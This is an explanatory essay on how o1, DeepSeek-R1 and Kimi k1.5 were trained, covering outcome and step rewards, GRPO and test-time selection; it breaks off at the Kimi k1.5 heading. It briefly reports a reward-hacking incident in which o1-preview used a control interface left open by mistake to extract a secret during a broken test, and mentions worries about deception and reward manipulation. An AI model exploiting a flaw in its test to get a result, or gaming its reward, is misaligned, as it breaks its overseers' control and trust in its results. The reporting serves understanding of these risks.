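# What the training reports for o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 show about the research behind reasoning models

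## Which lines of earlier research have a claim to reasoning models?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought (intermediate working in ordinary text) before it gives a final answer. OpenAI, an American company, introduced o1, the first reasoning model to reach a wide public, in September 2024. OpenAI's short launch post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), is the main public account of how o1 was trained. Two Chinese companies followed in January 2025 with their own models and much longer reports. DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and Moonshot AI published *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025).

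Three lines of earlier research have some claim to have led to reasoning models. Some researchers studied how people can oversee AI systems. Others built programs for Go and poker that search ahead before they move. Many more tried to make language models score higher on benchmarks. We can use the training reports to check these claims against what the developers did, but reading them requires a fair amount of technical vocabulary.

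### How a reasoning model learns

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Developers first train it to predict the next token on a very large body of text, and most of its knowledge comes from this stage. The procedure doesn't reserve any tokens for intermediate steps, so a model that answers a sum directly has to produce the answer in the next token or two.

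A chain of thought is the text a model writes on the way to its answer. Asked how many rolls are left after a baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 9, a model might write "4 × 6 = 24, and 24 − 9 = 15" before answering 15. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues showed how much this working can matter. They put eight worked examples into the prompt of PaLM, a large Google model, and with no further training it set a new record on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. When they prompted models to write a row of dots in place of the working, or to write the working after the answer, accuracy stayed about where it was without any working. The gain therefore depended on the content of the steps and on their coming before the answer.

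Here are three chains of thought, or traces, for the baker's rolls. All of them end in 15.

- **Clean:** 4 trays of 6 rolls make 4 × 6 = 24 rolls. 24 − 9 = 15.
- **Recovering:** 4 + 6 = 10 rolls. 10 − 9 = 1. Wait, each tray holds 6 rolls, so there are 4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 9 = 15.
- **Lucky:** A tray holds 6 rolls and the baker sold 9, so 6 + 9 = 15.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues wrote in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) that models of this kind had no mechanism for correcting their own errors. *DeepSeek-R1* includes an example of the recovering trace, in which the model writes "Wait, wait" partway through an algebra problem and starts again from the original equation. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues print an example of the lucky trace in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). The model correctly works out that a man uses 12 face masks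 every two days, but its reasoning relies on the false statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It chooses each token based on the problem and everything written so far. The policy writes several responses to a problem, and each response receives a numerical score, called the reward. Training then updates the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

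Suppose the policy samples the three traces above and a fourth response, which stops after 10 − 9 = 1 and answers 1. A program that compares the final number with 15 assigns rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. A common kind of update subtracts the average reward, 0.75, from each reward, which gives each right answer a weight of +0.25 and the wrong one a weight of −0.75. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and in the simplest version the same weight applies to every token. The slip "4 + 6 = 10" in the recovering trace therefore gets the same positive weight as the correction.

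Some algorithms deal with this by training a value model, a network that predicts the final reward from a partial response. For the recovering trace, a good value model would predict a low reward after the slip and a high one after the word "Wait", so the update could credit the correction alone. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1, has no value model. It compares several answers to the same question, much as in the example.

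An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. An answer checker is a program that gives this reward by matching a reference answer or running tests on code. Training against such checks is now known by a standard name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and is frequently used, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). For a task with no checker, such as writing a tactful letter, developers can train another model, called a learned judge, to score the whole response. Older papers call some of these judges verifiers or outcome reward models.

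### More computation at answer time

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while it answers, rather than while it trains. One way to use more of it is to let the chain of thought run longer. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each answer. Another way is to sample many responses and choose among them, either by majority vote or by best-of-N reranking, in which a trained model scores N answers and the system returns the top one. In the Stanford lecture slides *RL for LLMs* (2026), Noam Brown, who built poker programs before working on o1, reports that voting raised the score of Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a benchmark of competition problems. He notes that such gains flatten out before 100 samples. Chains of thought have been extended much further. According to Brown's slides,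 o1 worked for seconds, while current systems, which run models inside larger programs, work for days or weeks.

Extra thinking time helps only on some problems. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown contrasts solving a Sudoku with naming the capital of Bhutan. You can try possibilities in a Sudoku and recognise the solution when you find it, but if you don't know the capital of Bhutan, you won't work it out by thinking for two years.

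### Scoring the answer or scoring each step

An answer checker cannot tell the three traces apart. To do that, somebody has to look at the steps. A process reward model, or PRM, is a trained model that scores each step of a chain of thought, and it usually learns from human labels. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first step with a major mistake. Every step before it then counted as correct, and that step and everything after it counted as incorrect. Applied to the baker's rolls, their rule gives this:

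| Trace | Answer checker | Step labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 1 | correct throughout |
| Recovering | 1 | incorrect from "4 + 6 = 10" to the end, correction included |
| Lucky | 1 | incorrect at "6 + 9 = 15" |

Step labels identify traces that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, as intended. They also penalize traces in which the model makes a mistake and then corrects it, including the correction itself. That is reasonable for producing flawless written solutions, but much less so if you want a model that notices its mistakes.

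Training on many problems partly offsets the answer checker's weakness with lucky traces. If the baker has 5 trays, the right answer becomes 21, but adding 6 and 9 still gives 15 and no longer earns a reward. Uesato and colleagues argue more generally that bad steps in mathematics usually lead to wrong answers, so rewarding answers and rewarding steps should have similar effects, more so than in other fields.

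Correct answers sometimes come with faulty working, and the researchers measured how often. One of their models learned from its own solutions that had reached the right answer. Another learned to imitate complete human-written solutions. The two got nearly the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. Among problems with the right final answer, however, the first model made an error in its working 19.8% of the time, against 11.4% for the second. Both figures are rough. The 19.8% could be anything from 7.9% to 31.7%, depending on whether two annotators had to agree on an error or one was enough. I trust the direction of the difference more than its size, and the direction is what one would expect from a reward based only on the final answer.

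### Three lines of earlier work

Oversight research asks how people can judge and correct what AI systems produce, especially when a result looks good but may have been reached in a bad way. It includes training from human feedback, in which people compare responses and a model trained to predict their preferences supplies the reward. It also includes work on scoring individual reasoning steps. Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, wrote that from a safety perspective, they cared most about errors that an easy check of the final answer would miss. They also worried that, in the longer term, a system rewarded only for results might learn to manipulate the people or measurements that decide its reward. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI argued for step labels partly on similar grounds in *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

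Researchers in game search wanted programs that could beat the best players, ideally without copying them. Their standard example is AlphaZero (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*), which reached superhuman play from the rules alone by learning from wins and losses and searching before each move. It used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations and spends more effort on the branches that look best. The other example is poker, where, according to Brown's slides, research groups had been competing mainly by building bigger models when his team's program lost to four professionals over 80,000 hands in 2015. The slides then cover the benefits of planning during play and whether language models have any general equivalent.

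Engineering practice aims simply to make language models more capable. Wei and colleagues are a fair example. They mention that a chain of thought gives people a window into the model's behaviour, but their experiments mostly measure accuracy. This line of research also includes routine practices such as running generated code against tests, or sampling many solutions and training on those that reach the right answer, as in the 2022 method STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner).

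### What each line would lead one to expect

Imagine that someone from each line had written the recipe for a reasoning model, with the baker's rolls among the training problems.

The oversight researcher would use trained models to compute the reward. A learned judge would score the whole response, and a PRM trained on human labels like those in the table would score each step, so the lucky trace would get a low reward.

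The game-search researcher would build a tree. From the problem statement the policy would propose "4 × 6 = 24" and "4 + 6 = 10" as openings, a value model would rate them, and the search would put most of its effort into extending the better one. The policy would then learn from what the search preferred. (This is the specific version of the expectation. Brown points out in the Sequoia Capital interview that MCTS worked well for Go but not for poker, so somebody from this line might commit only to the looser idea that time spent before acting pays off.)

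The engineer would write a few lines of code to check whether each response's last number is 15, sample many responses, reward those that pass, and ask for more computing power.

Some people did expect a more elaborate design. In January 2025, when o1's design was still unknown to outsiders, *Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Barth and colleagues, 2025) said that emerging analyses pointed to MCTS or a related search, reinforcement learning and process-based supervision as likely ingredients. In the general architecture it describes, a policy extends a tree and a value model evaluates it. The paper also traces these models to a different set of origins: large language models, reinforcement learning in the style of AlphaZero, and growing computing power. It doesn't list oversight research as a separate origin, although it includes step-level supervision among the components.

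Any such family tree is somewhat artificial, because the lines share people and methods. Ilya Sutskever co-authored both the original AlphaGo paper and *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Hunter Lightman, the first author of the latter, went on to work on o1 with Brown. He told Sequoia Capital that he had spent most of his time at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics, which is an engineering aim, although his paper has a section on alignment. The methods are just as mixed. Uesato and colleagues had safety motives, but they took their training loop from game-playing AI, used word problems that Cobbe and colleagues had collected to improve accuracy, and ran STaR as one of their variants. Cobbe and colleagues trained a judge that makes a prediction after every token, and they note that it can be viewed as a value function, so the same network can count as an oversight tool or as part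 of game search. The three labels are best taken as names for researchers' aims, and even then one paper can have two.

These expectations are still specific enough to check, but some are easier to meet than others. Almost any large training run involves many samples and a lot of compute, so some of the expectations from engineering practice are easy to meet. A PRM, a search tree or a value model is a definite component, which a developer either used or didn't. The question is therefore which expectations the disclosed recipes of o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 met: trained judges and step labels, a tree and a value model, or answer checkers with more samples and more compute.

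## What did OpenAI disclose about how o1 was trained?

OpenAI disclosed the general method, reinforcement learning on chains of thought, but left out most of the details needed to tell which of the three expected recipes o1 matches. Its longest account is the system card, a report mostly about safety tests that a developer publishes alongside a model. OpenAI released the first *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) on 12 September with o1-preview, an early version of the model, and o1-mini, a faster one. It released a revised card for o1 itself (OpenAI, 2024) on 5 December.

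### The system card

Both cards have a nearly identical section on data and training. OpenAI writes that it used reinforcement learning to teach the models complex reasoning, and that through training they learn to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The rest of the section is about data. OpenAI used public web data, open-source datasets, paywalled and specialised material from partners, and datasets it built itself. It then filtered the data to reduce personal information and remove harmful content.

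OpenAI describes all of this as data for pre-training, the initial next-token stage. For the reinforcement learning stage, it doesn't say which problems the policy was trained on, how many responses the policy sampled for each, which algorithm updated it, or what supplied the reward. It also doesn't say whether it used PRMs or tree search, so any of the three recipes imagined for the baker's rolls would fit what it disclosed.

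In the body of both versions of the card, the word "reward" appears only in the phrase "reward hacking", where a model gets a high score in an easier way than its developers intended. One example comes from the cybersecurity tests in the September card. o1-preview was supposed to break into a program and read a secret text, but a bug in the test set-up kept the program from starting. The model found a control interface that somebody had left open by mistake, and used it to launch a new copy of the program with a command that printed the secret. This happened during a test, so it doesn't show what OpenAI rewarded in training.

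OpenAI warns that deception could emerge from reward hacking "during the RLHF alignment step", for instance if training for user satisfaction made the model overly agreeable. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) normally relies on a learned judge, so o1's training apparently included one at some point. OpenAI mentions the step only in passing, though, and doesn't connect it with mathematics or code. The December card also describes supervised training on conflicting instructions, which taught o1 to put an app developer's instructions above a user's. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was evidently one of several training stages.

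OpenAI told some of its outside testers little more. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, didn't know which tool formats o1 had trained with and lacked other relevant information about the training procedure. OpenAI lists this among the reasons METR's results may understate what o1 could do.

Besides Lightman and Brown, the December card's "foundational contributors" include Karl Cobbe and Vineet Kosaraju, who had worked on trained judges, and Jason Wei, who had worked on chain-of-thought prompting. The project included people from all three lines of research, so the list is equally compatible with all three recipes.

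### A learned judge at test time

The launch post adds two graphs showing that o1's accuracy on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, rises with training compute and with test-time compute. Both plot the accuracy of a single answer, so the test-time graph doesn't show the effect of voting among many answers. But a system that searched a tree internally and returned one answer could produce the same graph, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it varied the thinking time.

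The post does exclude one kind of reward. OpenAI wrote that it could not train user preferences or compliance with its policies into the chain of thought, because it wanted to be able to monitor the model's reasoning. That rules out a judge that penalises a rude or disobedient chain of thought, but not a PRM that checks the arithmetic.

The most suggestive results are from the 2024 AIME exams, which have 15 problems each. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 12% of the problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one sample per problem, 83% with a majority vote over 64 samples, and 93% when a "learned scoring function" reranked 1,000 samples.

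The last figure shows that by September 2024 OpenAI had a trained model that could often pick out correct solutions to hard competition problems without seeing the answers. If 300 of 1,000 solutions to a problem reach the right answer but 400 agree on the same wrong one, a majority vote picks the wrong answer, and drawing more samples won't help. A scorer that can recognise a good solution may still rank one of the 300 first. OpenAI didn't disclose in the post whether its model scored whole solutions or individual steps.

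The scorer's contribution is less certain. OpenAI changed both the number of samples and the method of choosing among them, and it gave no result for a vote among 1,000 samples. If accuracy from voting levels off before 100 samples, as Brown reported for Minerva, then the scorer accounts for most of the last ten points. But Minerva is a different model, and ten points on this exam is only 1.4 problems.

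Either way, oversight research deserves some credit for this result, o1's best score. But the result doesn't show what reward was used in training, because reranking happens after training and doesn't change the policy's parameters. In training, the developer can choose problems whose answers it already has. AIME answers are whole numbers, so a few lines of code can check them. In an exam, the system doesn't have the answers, so it needs a way to estimate which solution is right. A developer could sensibly use an answer checker for training and a learned judge for the exam, or use the judge for both, and the reported 93% would be compatible with either choice.

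### Choosing programs at the informatics olympiad

OpenAI also entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. Contestants have ten hours to solve six problems and can make up to 50 submissions per problem. This version, o1-ioi, had received further reinforcement learning on programming. It scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. OpenAI calculated that submitting 50 of its programs at random would have scored 156 on average, so selecting which programs to submit added nearly 60 points. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem and used no selection, the score rose to 362.14, just above the threshold for a gold medal. o1-ioi could therefore write enough good programs for gold, but the selection procedure didn't include enough of them in the 50 submissions allowed per problem.

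OpenAI described the procedure in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a paper from February 2025. IOI problems consist of subtasks that earn separate points, and the system treated each subtask as its own problem:

1. o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs.
2. It wrote further programs to generate test inputs and to check that those inputs were valid. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the checks accepted it.
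3. The system ran the candidates on 256 such inputs and put those with identical outputs in the same cluster.
4. It scored each candidate using a learned scoring function, its errors on the generated inputs and any failures on the contest's public tests. The engineers had tuned the weights on problems from earlier olympiads.
5. It submitted the best candidates from the best clusters, starting with the hardest subtask.

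The IOI scores don't separate the learned scorer's contribution from the rest. Results on Codeforces, a contest website that rates programmers much as chess rates players, come closer to doing so. o1-ioi had a rating of 1807 without any selection. Discarding programs that failed the public tests, the simplest step, raised it to 2092, and the full procedure raised it to 2214. Running code against tests that come with the problem therefore accounts for 285 of the 407 points gained, and everything else, including the learned scorer, added 122. Codeforces points may be harder to gain near the top, so this split may understate the contribution of the later steps.

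### Did more training make selection unnecessary?

The same paper also reports results for o3, o1's successor. An early version of o3 reached 2724 on Codeforces without the hand-built procedure, compared with the 2214 that o1-ioi had reached with it. A later version scored 395.64 on the 2024 IOI problems within the 50-submission limit, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most test-time compute.

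o3 had also learned to do some of the checking itself. On problems where it was hard to verify a solution, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, then compared the two programs' outputs on small inputs. This partly reproduces what engineers had built by hand for o1-ioi. OpenAI concluded that large-scale reinforcement learning had made the hand-built procedure unnecessary.

The comparison shows only that a stronger model without o1-ioi's selection procedure beat a weaker model with it. OpenAI trained o3 with much more compute than o1 and didn't report how o3 would do with the procedure, which might still have added points to o3's score. OpenAI also used a very crude form of selection for o3 when it picked the 50 programs with the longest reasoning from a pool of 1,024.

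The paper also leaves the training reward unclear. OpenAI calls programming problems "objectively gradable", but gives this as a reason for testing models on them. The paper also seems to conflict with the system card about o1's use of tools. OpenAI wrote in the February paper that it had trained o1 to write and run code in a secure environment, but it had written in the December system card that o1 "does not support code execution or file editing tools". Perhaps the released model lacked a tool that o1 had used in training, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

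A more recent system offers another test of OpenAI's conclusion. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 IOI problems, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant. No AI system had previously beaten the top human on an IOI problem set. The team ran it unofficially during the contest, under the same time and submission limits as the contestants.

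It relies heavily on a test-time procedure called GenCorrect. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and the system submits ten that differ from one another. The model then receives their scores on each subtask and tries again. After five rounds, it has used its 50 submissions. On the 2025 IOI problems, GenCorrect raised the score of the team's larger model from 304 points with a single program to 502, and that of the smaller model from 291 to 468.

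Selection and refinement still helped a great deal in 2026, but the gains came over successive rounds, as the model used real scores to improve its next attempts. For the live contest, the team expanded the last round to 1,000 programs and ranked them using tests and a scoring script that the model had written. This is quite close to o1-ioi's 2024 procedure, without the learned scorer, and it brought no clear gain. The live score of 535.4 was well within the range of five later runs with the standard procedure, which scored from 495.0 to 545.8 and averaged 521.72.

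The NVIDIA team also didn't test the effect of much more reinforcement learning. They didn't have the resources to do this training on code for the larger model. For the smaller one, they used GRPO with a checker that gave 1 to programs that earned full credit and 0 to all others, which raised its score on the 2025 problems from 280 to 291. Most of the earlier improvement, from 130 to 280, came from training it to imitate 1.2 million reasoning traces written by another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Ficek and colleagues note that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all the sampled programs succeed or all of them fail, which may be one reason the gain from GRPO was small.

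So a weaker version of OpenAI's lesson holds. A stronger model can make a procedure hand-built for an earlier model seem pointless, but a team competing with a fixed model can still gain a lot from building one.

### How outsiders filled the gap

Before January 2025, outsiders trying to reproduce o1 had to work from the launch post, its sample chains of thought and the system card. In December 2024, *Scaling of Search and Learning*, by Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, proposed a reconstruction built around search. The same month, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open language models, argued in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* that OpenAI could have built o1 without search.

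| | OpenAI's documents | Zeng and colleagues | Lambert in Interconnects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for mathematics and code in training | not stated | probably a PRM | checks of final answers, plus a language model that finds errors in reasoning chains |
| How the policy produced practice solutions | not stated | best-of-N or tree search | plain sampling |
| How o1 uses more compute on an answer | more time thinking, no method given | one chain that keeps revising itself | one long chain |

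Zeng and colleagues followed AlphaGo Zero, a Go program closely related to AlphaZero, in having the policy learn from what tree search finds. They reasoned that long chains of thought have so many possible continuations that plain sampling would rarely find good ones, so search would provide better training data. They also favoured a PRM because a single reward at the end of a long chain gives little guidance about the steps.

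They didn't expect o1 to use tree search at test time. The sample chains in the launch post read like a single train of thought with corrections along the way, and searching a tree of long chains would take a lot of compute. They also pointed out that extensive search guided by a learned reward model can make results worse, because it finds solutions that the reward model scores too highly. o1 kept improving with more compute, which suggested to them that it relied mainly on its own evaluation of its reasoning.

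These are reasons why a design might work well, and Zeng and colleagues label their conclusions as speculation. They also define "search" very broadly. They count best-of-N as a tree search with a depth of one and describe ordinary trial and error in reinforcement learning as search, so almost any recipe that samples several answers would qualify. Their guess that OpenAI used a PRM is much riskier, because a PRM is a specific component that OpenAI may not have used.

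Other researchers tried to build such a system. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024), a progress report from October, describes work on reward models and on trees of reasoning steps, which the team turned into long chains of thought. The follow-up, *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024), explains the conversion. In the example of the baker's rolls, one branch of the tree might start with "4 + 6 = 10" and another with "4 × 6 = 24". The method would follow the first branch for a while, have a language model point out the mistake, and continue along the second. This produces the recovering trace, and the team fine-tuned models on traces like it.

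This makes o1's published chains of thought weak evidence about its training. A model can write "Wait" and change course because it imitates traces that somebody assembled from a tree, or because it learned through trial and error that changing course earns more reward, and the text could look the same either way. By November the replication team had turned to a shortcut, distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's reasoning. They describe it as the cheaper and more reliable way to get long chains of thought.

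In an earlier post, Lambert had guessed, much as Zeng and colleagues did, that OpenAI rewarded individual steps during training and used a shallow search at test time. In December he dropped both ideas and looked for the simplest explanation that would still fit. He started from a lecture by Sasha Rush, a computer science professor, who had listed four possible methods: guessing and checking, process rewards, AlphaZero-style search, and learning to correct mistakes. Lambert kept the first and the last.

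Lambert based his case partly on the graph of accuracy against test-time compute, which many readers had taken as a sign of search. He showed how to produce such a graph without search, by having the model answer each problem many times, grouping the answers by length, and plotting each group's accuracy. The repeated answers are needed because harder problems probably draw longer answers, which would otherwise distort the curve. He also doubted that anyone could copy AlphaZero's method directly, because Go has clearly defined moves, whereas a language model would have to produce reasoning one step at a time, branch reliably and have each step verified.

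Lambert also had experience from working on Tülu 3, an open language model. His team left a training run that used only outcome rewards going for much longer than was useful, and the model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one chain of thought. He gives no figures, but the anecdote suggests that self-checking can appear without tree search or scores for individual steps.

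As part of his alternative, Lambert thought that a language model would read reasoning chains, find where they had gone wrong and write a better next step. He conceded that this is close in spirit to process rewards. He also expected OpenAI to use learned verifiers for subjects beyond mathematics and code, and thought it might have used process rewards to create early training examples. Lambert wrote that OpenAI trained o1 on many problems with checkable answers, which goes beyond what the launch post and the system card disclosed.

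OpenAI's documents fit both reconstructions, but Lambert's had the advantage that others could test its central idea without knowing more about o1. They needed a capable language model, many problems with known answers, and enough compute to see whether rewarding the model only for correct answers would produce long chains of thought in which it corrects its own mistakes.

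## What rewarded DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 during training?

While learning to reason, both models received most of their reward for correct final answers. Lambert had guessed that o1 learned this way, and in January 2025 DeepSeek published work that in effect tested the guess. DeepSeek gave a strong language model tens of thousands of problems with known answers and rewarded it for correct answers. Moonshot AI trained Kimi k1.5 similarly, but used a different algorithm and selected problems more strictly.

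### R1-Zero, the simplest version

*DeepSeek-R1* describes two models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only learned to predict the next token. Developers usually fine-tune such a model on example responses before they begin reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that step because solutions written by people tend to leave out the writer's doubts and checks, so a model that imitates them may never try expressing doubts or checking its work. It explains this in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the report published in *Nature* later in 2025.

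Training repeated these steps:

1. DeepSeek put a question into a short template, which asked for the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. The template contained no instruction to check the work or try a second method.
2. The policy wrote a group of responses.
3. A program gave each response an accuracy reward. In mathematics, it compared the final answer, which the policy had to put in a fixed place such as a box, with a reference answer. For programming problems, it ran the code on test cases.
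4. A second check gave a format reward to responses with the reasoning inside its tags.
5. GRPO updated the policy.

DeepSeek used no trained reward model in this run, and nothing in it examined whether the reasoning made sense.

### How GRPO turns rewards into an update

A right answer to an easy question shouldn't count for as much as a right answer to a hard one. GRPO starts by subtracting the group's average reward, as in the earlier example of the baker's rolls, and then divides by the spread of the rewards. For a group of eight answers with rewards r₁ to r₈, answer i gets a weight called the advantage:

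Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₈)) / std(r₁, …, r₈)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

Suppose two of the eight answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If all eight answers follow the format, the format reward has no effect on these values, because it raises every reward and the mean by the same amount.

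Every token in an answer still gets the same credit, so if an answer makes the slip "4 + 6 = 10" but recovers and succeeds, the slip gets +1.73 along with its correction. The policy can learn to avoid the slip only through comparison across answers. Suppose five of the eight answers begin with the slip and only one of them recovers. Added up over the group, the slip gets 1.73 − 4 × 0.58, or about −0.6, while the correction appears only in the answer that recovers and gets +1.73. With enough samples, GRPO can therefore discourage the slip and encourage the correction without anyone labelling individual steps.

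Ficek and colleagues noted that the policy learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong. In the formula, every reward in such a group equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (The formula then divides zero by zero, which a developer has to handle separately.) GRPO therefore needs a base model that already solves some of the problems some of the time. If a policy solves a problem once in 100 attempts, only about 15% of groups of 16 answers will contain a right one, and the policy will learn nothing about that problem from the other 85%.

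GRPO's full objective limits how fast the policy changes in two ways. First, it multiplies each answer's advantage by the ratio of the answer's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that generated it, and clips this ratio. If the limit were 20%, an answer with a positive advantage would add nothing more to the objective once it had become 1.2 times as probable. The ratio matters because developers typically use one large batch of answers for several updates. In a smaller run with a 32-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek sampled 8,192 answers at a time (16 for each question) and split them into 16 batches for successive updates. Second, the objective penalizes the policy for drifting away from a reference model. DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference with the latest policy (every 400 steps in the smaller run), so the policy could still change a lot over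 thousands of steps.

GRPO is a simplified form of PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard algorithm for training language models on human feedback. PPO usually applies the drift penalty at every token, so the total penalty grows with the length of the response. DeepSeek suspects that this discourages long chains of thought, and GRPO avoids the problem by putting the penalty in the overall objective. GRPO also saves the memory and computation that a value model would need. In DeepSeek's comparison on competition mathematics, using a model with 16 billion parameters, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting but came close after careful tuning.

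### What R1-Zero learned

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and a majority vote over 64 answers raised it to 86.7%. The last two figures are close to those in OpenAI's launch post for o1. The gains were largest on hard problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels, the model quickly reached 90% to 95% on the three easiest levels and stayed there, while its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%.

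The chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no part of the reward favoured length. DeepSeek also had three people list reflective words, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and counted them during training. The count rose five- to sevenfold, probably in part because there was more text. That makes it weaker evidence than the accuracy curves, but it fits the examples DeepSeek printed of the model stopping and starting again.

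This is good evidence that Lambert's central idea works. DeepSeek obtained long, self-correcting chains of thought without a search tree, step labels or example solutions to imitate. But DeepSeek notes that V3-Base's training text included a great deal of mathematics and code, and with it many examples of worked reasoning. Some web pages in that text also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it hadn't added on purpose. Reinforcement learning may therefore have made the model do more often what it could already do occasionally.

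Training R1-Zero was also fairly cheap. DeepSeek used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, which it estimates cost $202,000. It puts the total for R1-Zero and R1 at $294,000. Neither figure includes training the base model.

### The four stages of R1

R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and often mixed languages. DeepSeek built R1 for users, in four stages:

1. **Cold start.** DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand long chains of thought.
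2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** It used the same method as for R1-Zero, and added a reward for the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the right language.
3. **Supervised training.** Using the model from stage 2, it sampled several answers per problem and kept the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 others, on tasks such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned V3-Base again from scratch on all 800,000.
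4. **Mixed reinforcement learning.** Checkable problems kept their rule-based rewards, while trained reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness on general requests.

The cold-start examples took a lot of manual work. DeepSeek sampled solutions from R1-Zero, kept the correct, readable ones, and had annotators rewrite some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. A language model rewrote further examples in the same style, and people checked the results. In the January report, DeepSeek said that these examples stabilised early training and improved both performance and readability. In the *Nature* supplement, it said that the motivation was mainly product-driven, since users like reasoning in the first person, and warned that R1's vivid reasoning style mostly reflects DeepSeek's own engineering.

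R1's chatty "I" and "wait" are therefore poor evidence of what reinforcement learning produces by itself, for the same reason that o1's published chains of thought are. R1-Zero is better evidence on that question.

DeepSeek deliberately used the language reward to train for something other than accuracy. It tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter model, whose mixing of languages got steadily worse without it. The reward kept the model to one language, left its mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered its programming scores.

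Most of the 800,000 examples were problems with checkable answers, with about 395,000 in mathematics and 211,000 in code, but only about 10,000 each in science and logic. To keep the text readable, DeepSeek removed chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. For some of the added problems, a language model compared the answer with the reference because no simple rule could do so.

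Together, these stages improved programming much more than mathematics. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, compared with R1-Zero's 71.0%, and 97.3% on a 500-problem subset of MATH, compared with 95.9%. R1's Codeforces rating was 2029, compared with R1-Zero's 1444. R1-Zero's simpler recipe was therefore enough to produce most of R1's mathematical ability, but much of R1's programming ability depended on the additional stages.

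### The problems that DeepSeek could check

DeepSeek left the training problems vague in January and described them in the *Nature* supplement. The reasoning problems fall into four groups.

| Subject | Prompts | Required answer | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 26,000 | number, expression or equation | match with the reference answer |
| Code | 17,000 competition problems, plus 8,000 bug fixes | working program or repaired code | hidden tests or unit tests |
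| Science | 22,000 | one of four to eight options | match with the right option |
| Logic | 15,000 | option or number | automatic, by a method that depends on the puzzle |

The total is either 80,000 or 88,000 problems, because DeepSeek's text lists 8,000 bug fixes in addition to the 17,000 competition problems, but its summary table gives 17,000 for both together.

For a bug fix, the policy received the faulty code and a description of a real problem from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It also received unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of behaviour. The faulty code failed at least some of these tests, and the policy had to make all of them pass. The logic problems included brain-teasers from the web and puzzles that DeepSeek could generate with a program, such as making 24 from four numbers.

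DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because it's difficult to determine whether they are correct. This limits the training method, because proving things is most of what mathematicians do, and this kind of answer checker can reward only problems whose answer is a short expression.

Even for code, ready-made checks were often unavailable, because programming contests rarely publish their full test cases. For 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, a similar site, DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generate test inputs, including very large ones to catch slow solutions. DeepSeek then ran known solutions on these inputs, discarded tests that correct solutions failed, and chose from the rest tests that incorrect solutions failed. It describes this procedure as part of preparing the cold-start examples, so the tests used for rewards may have come from elsewhere.

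### Kimi k1.5

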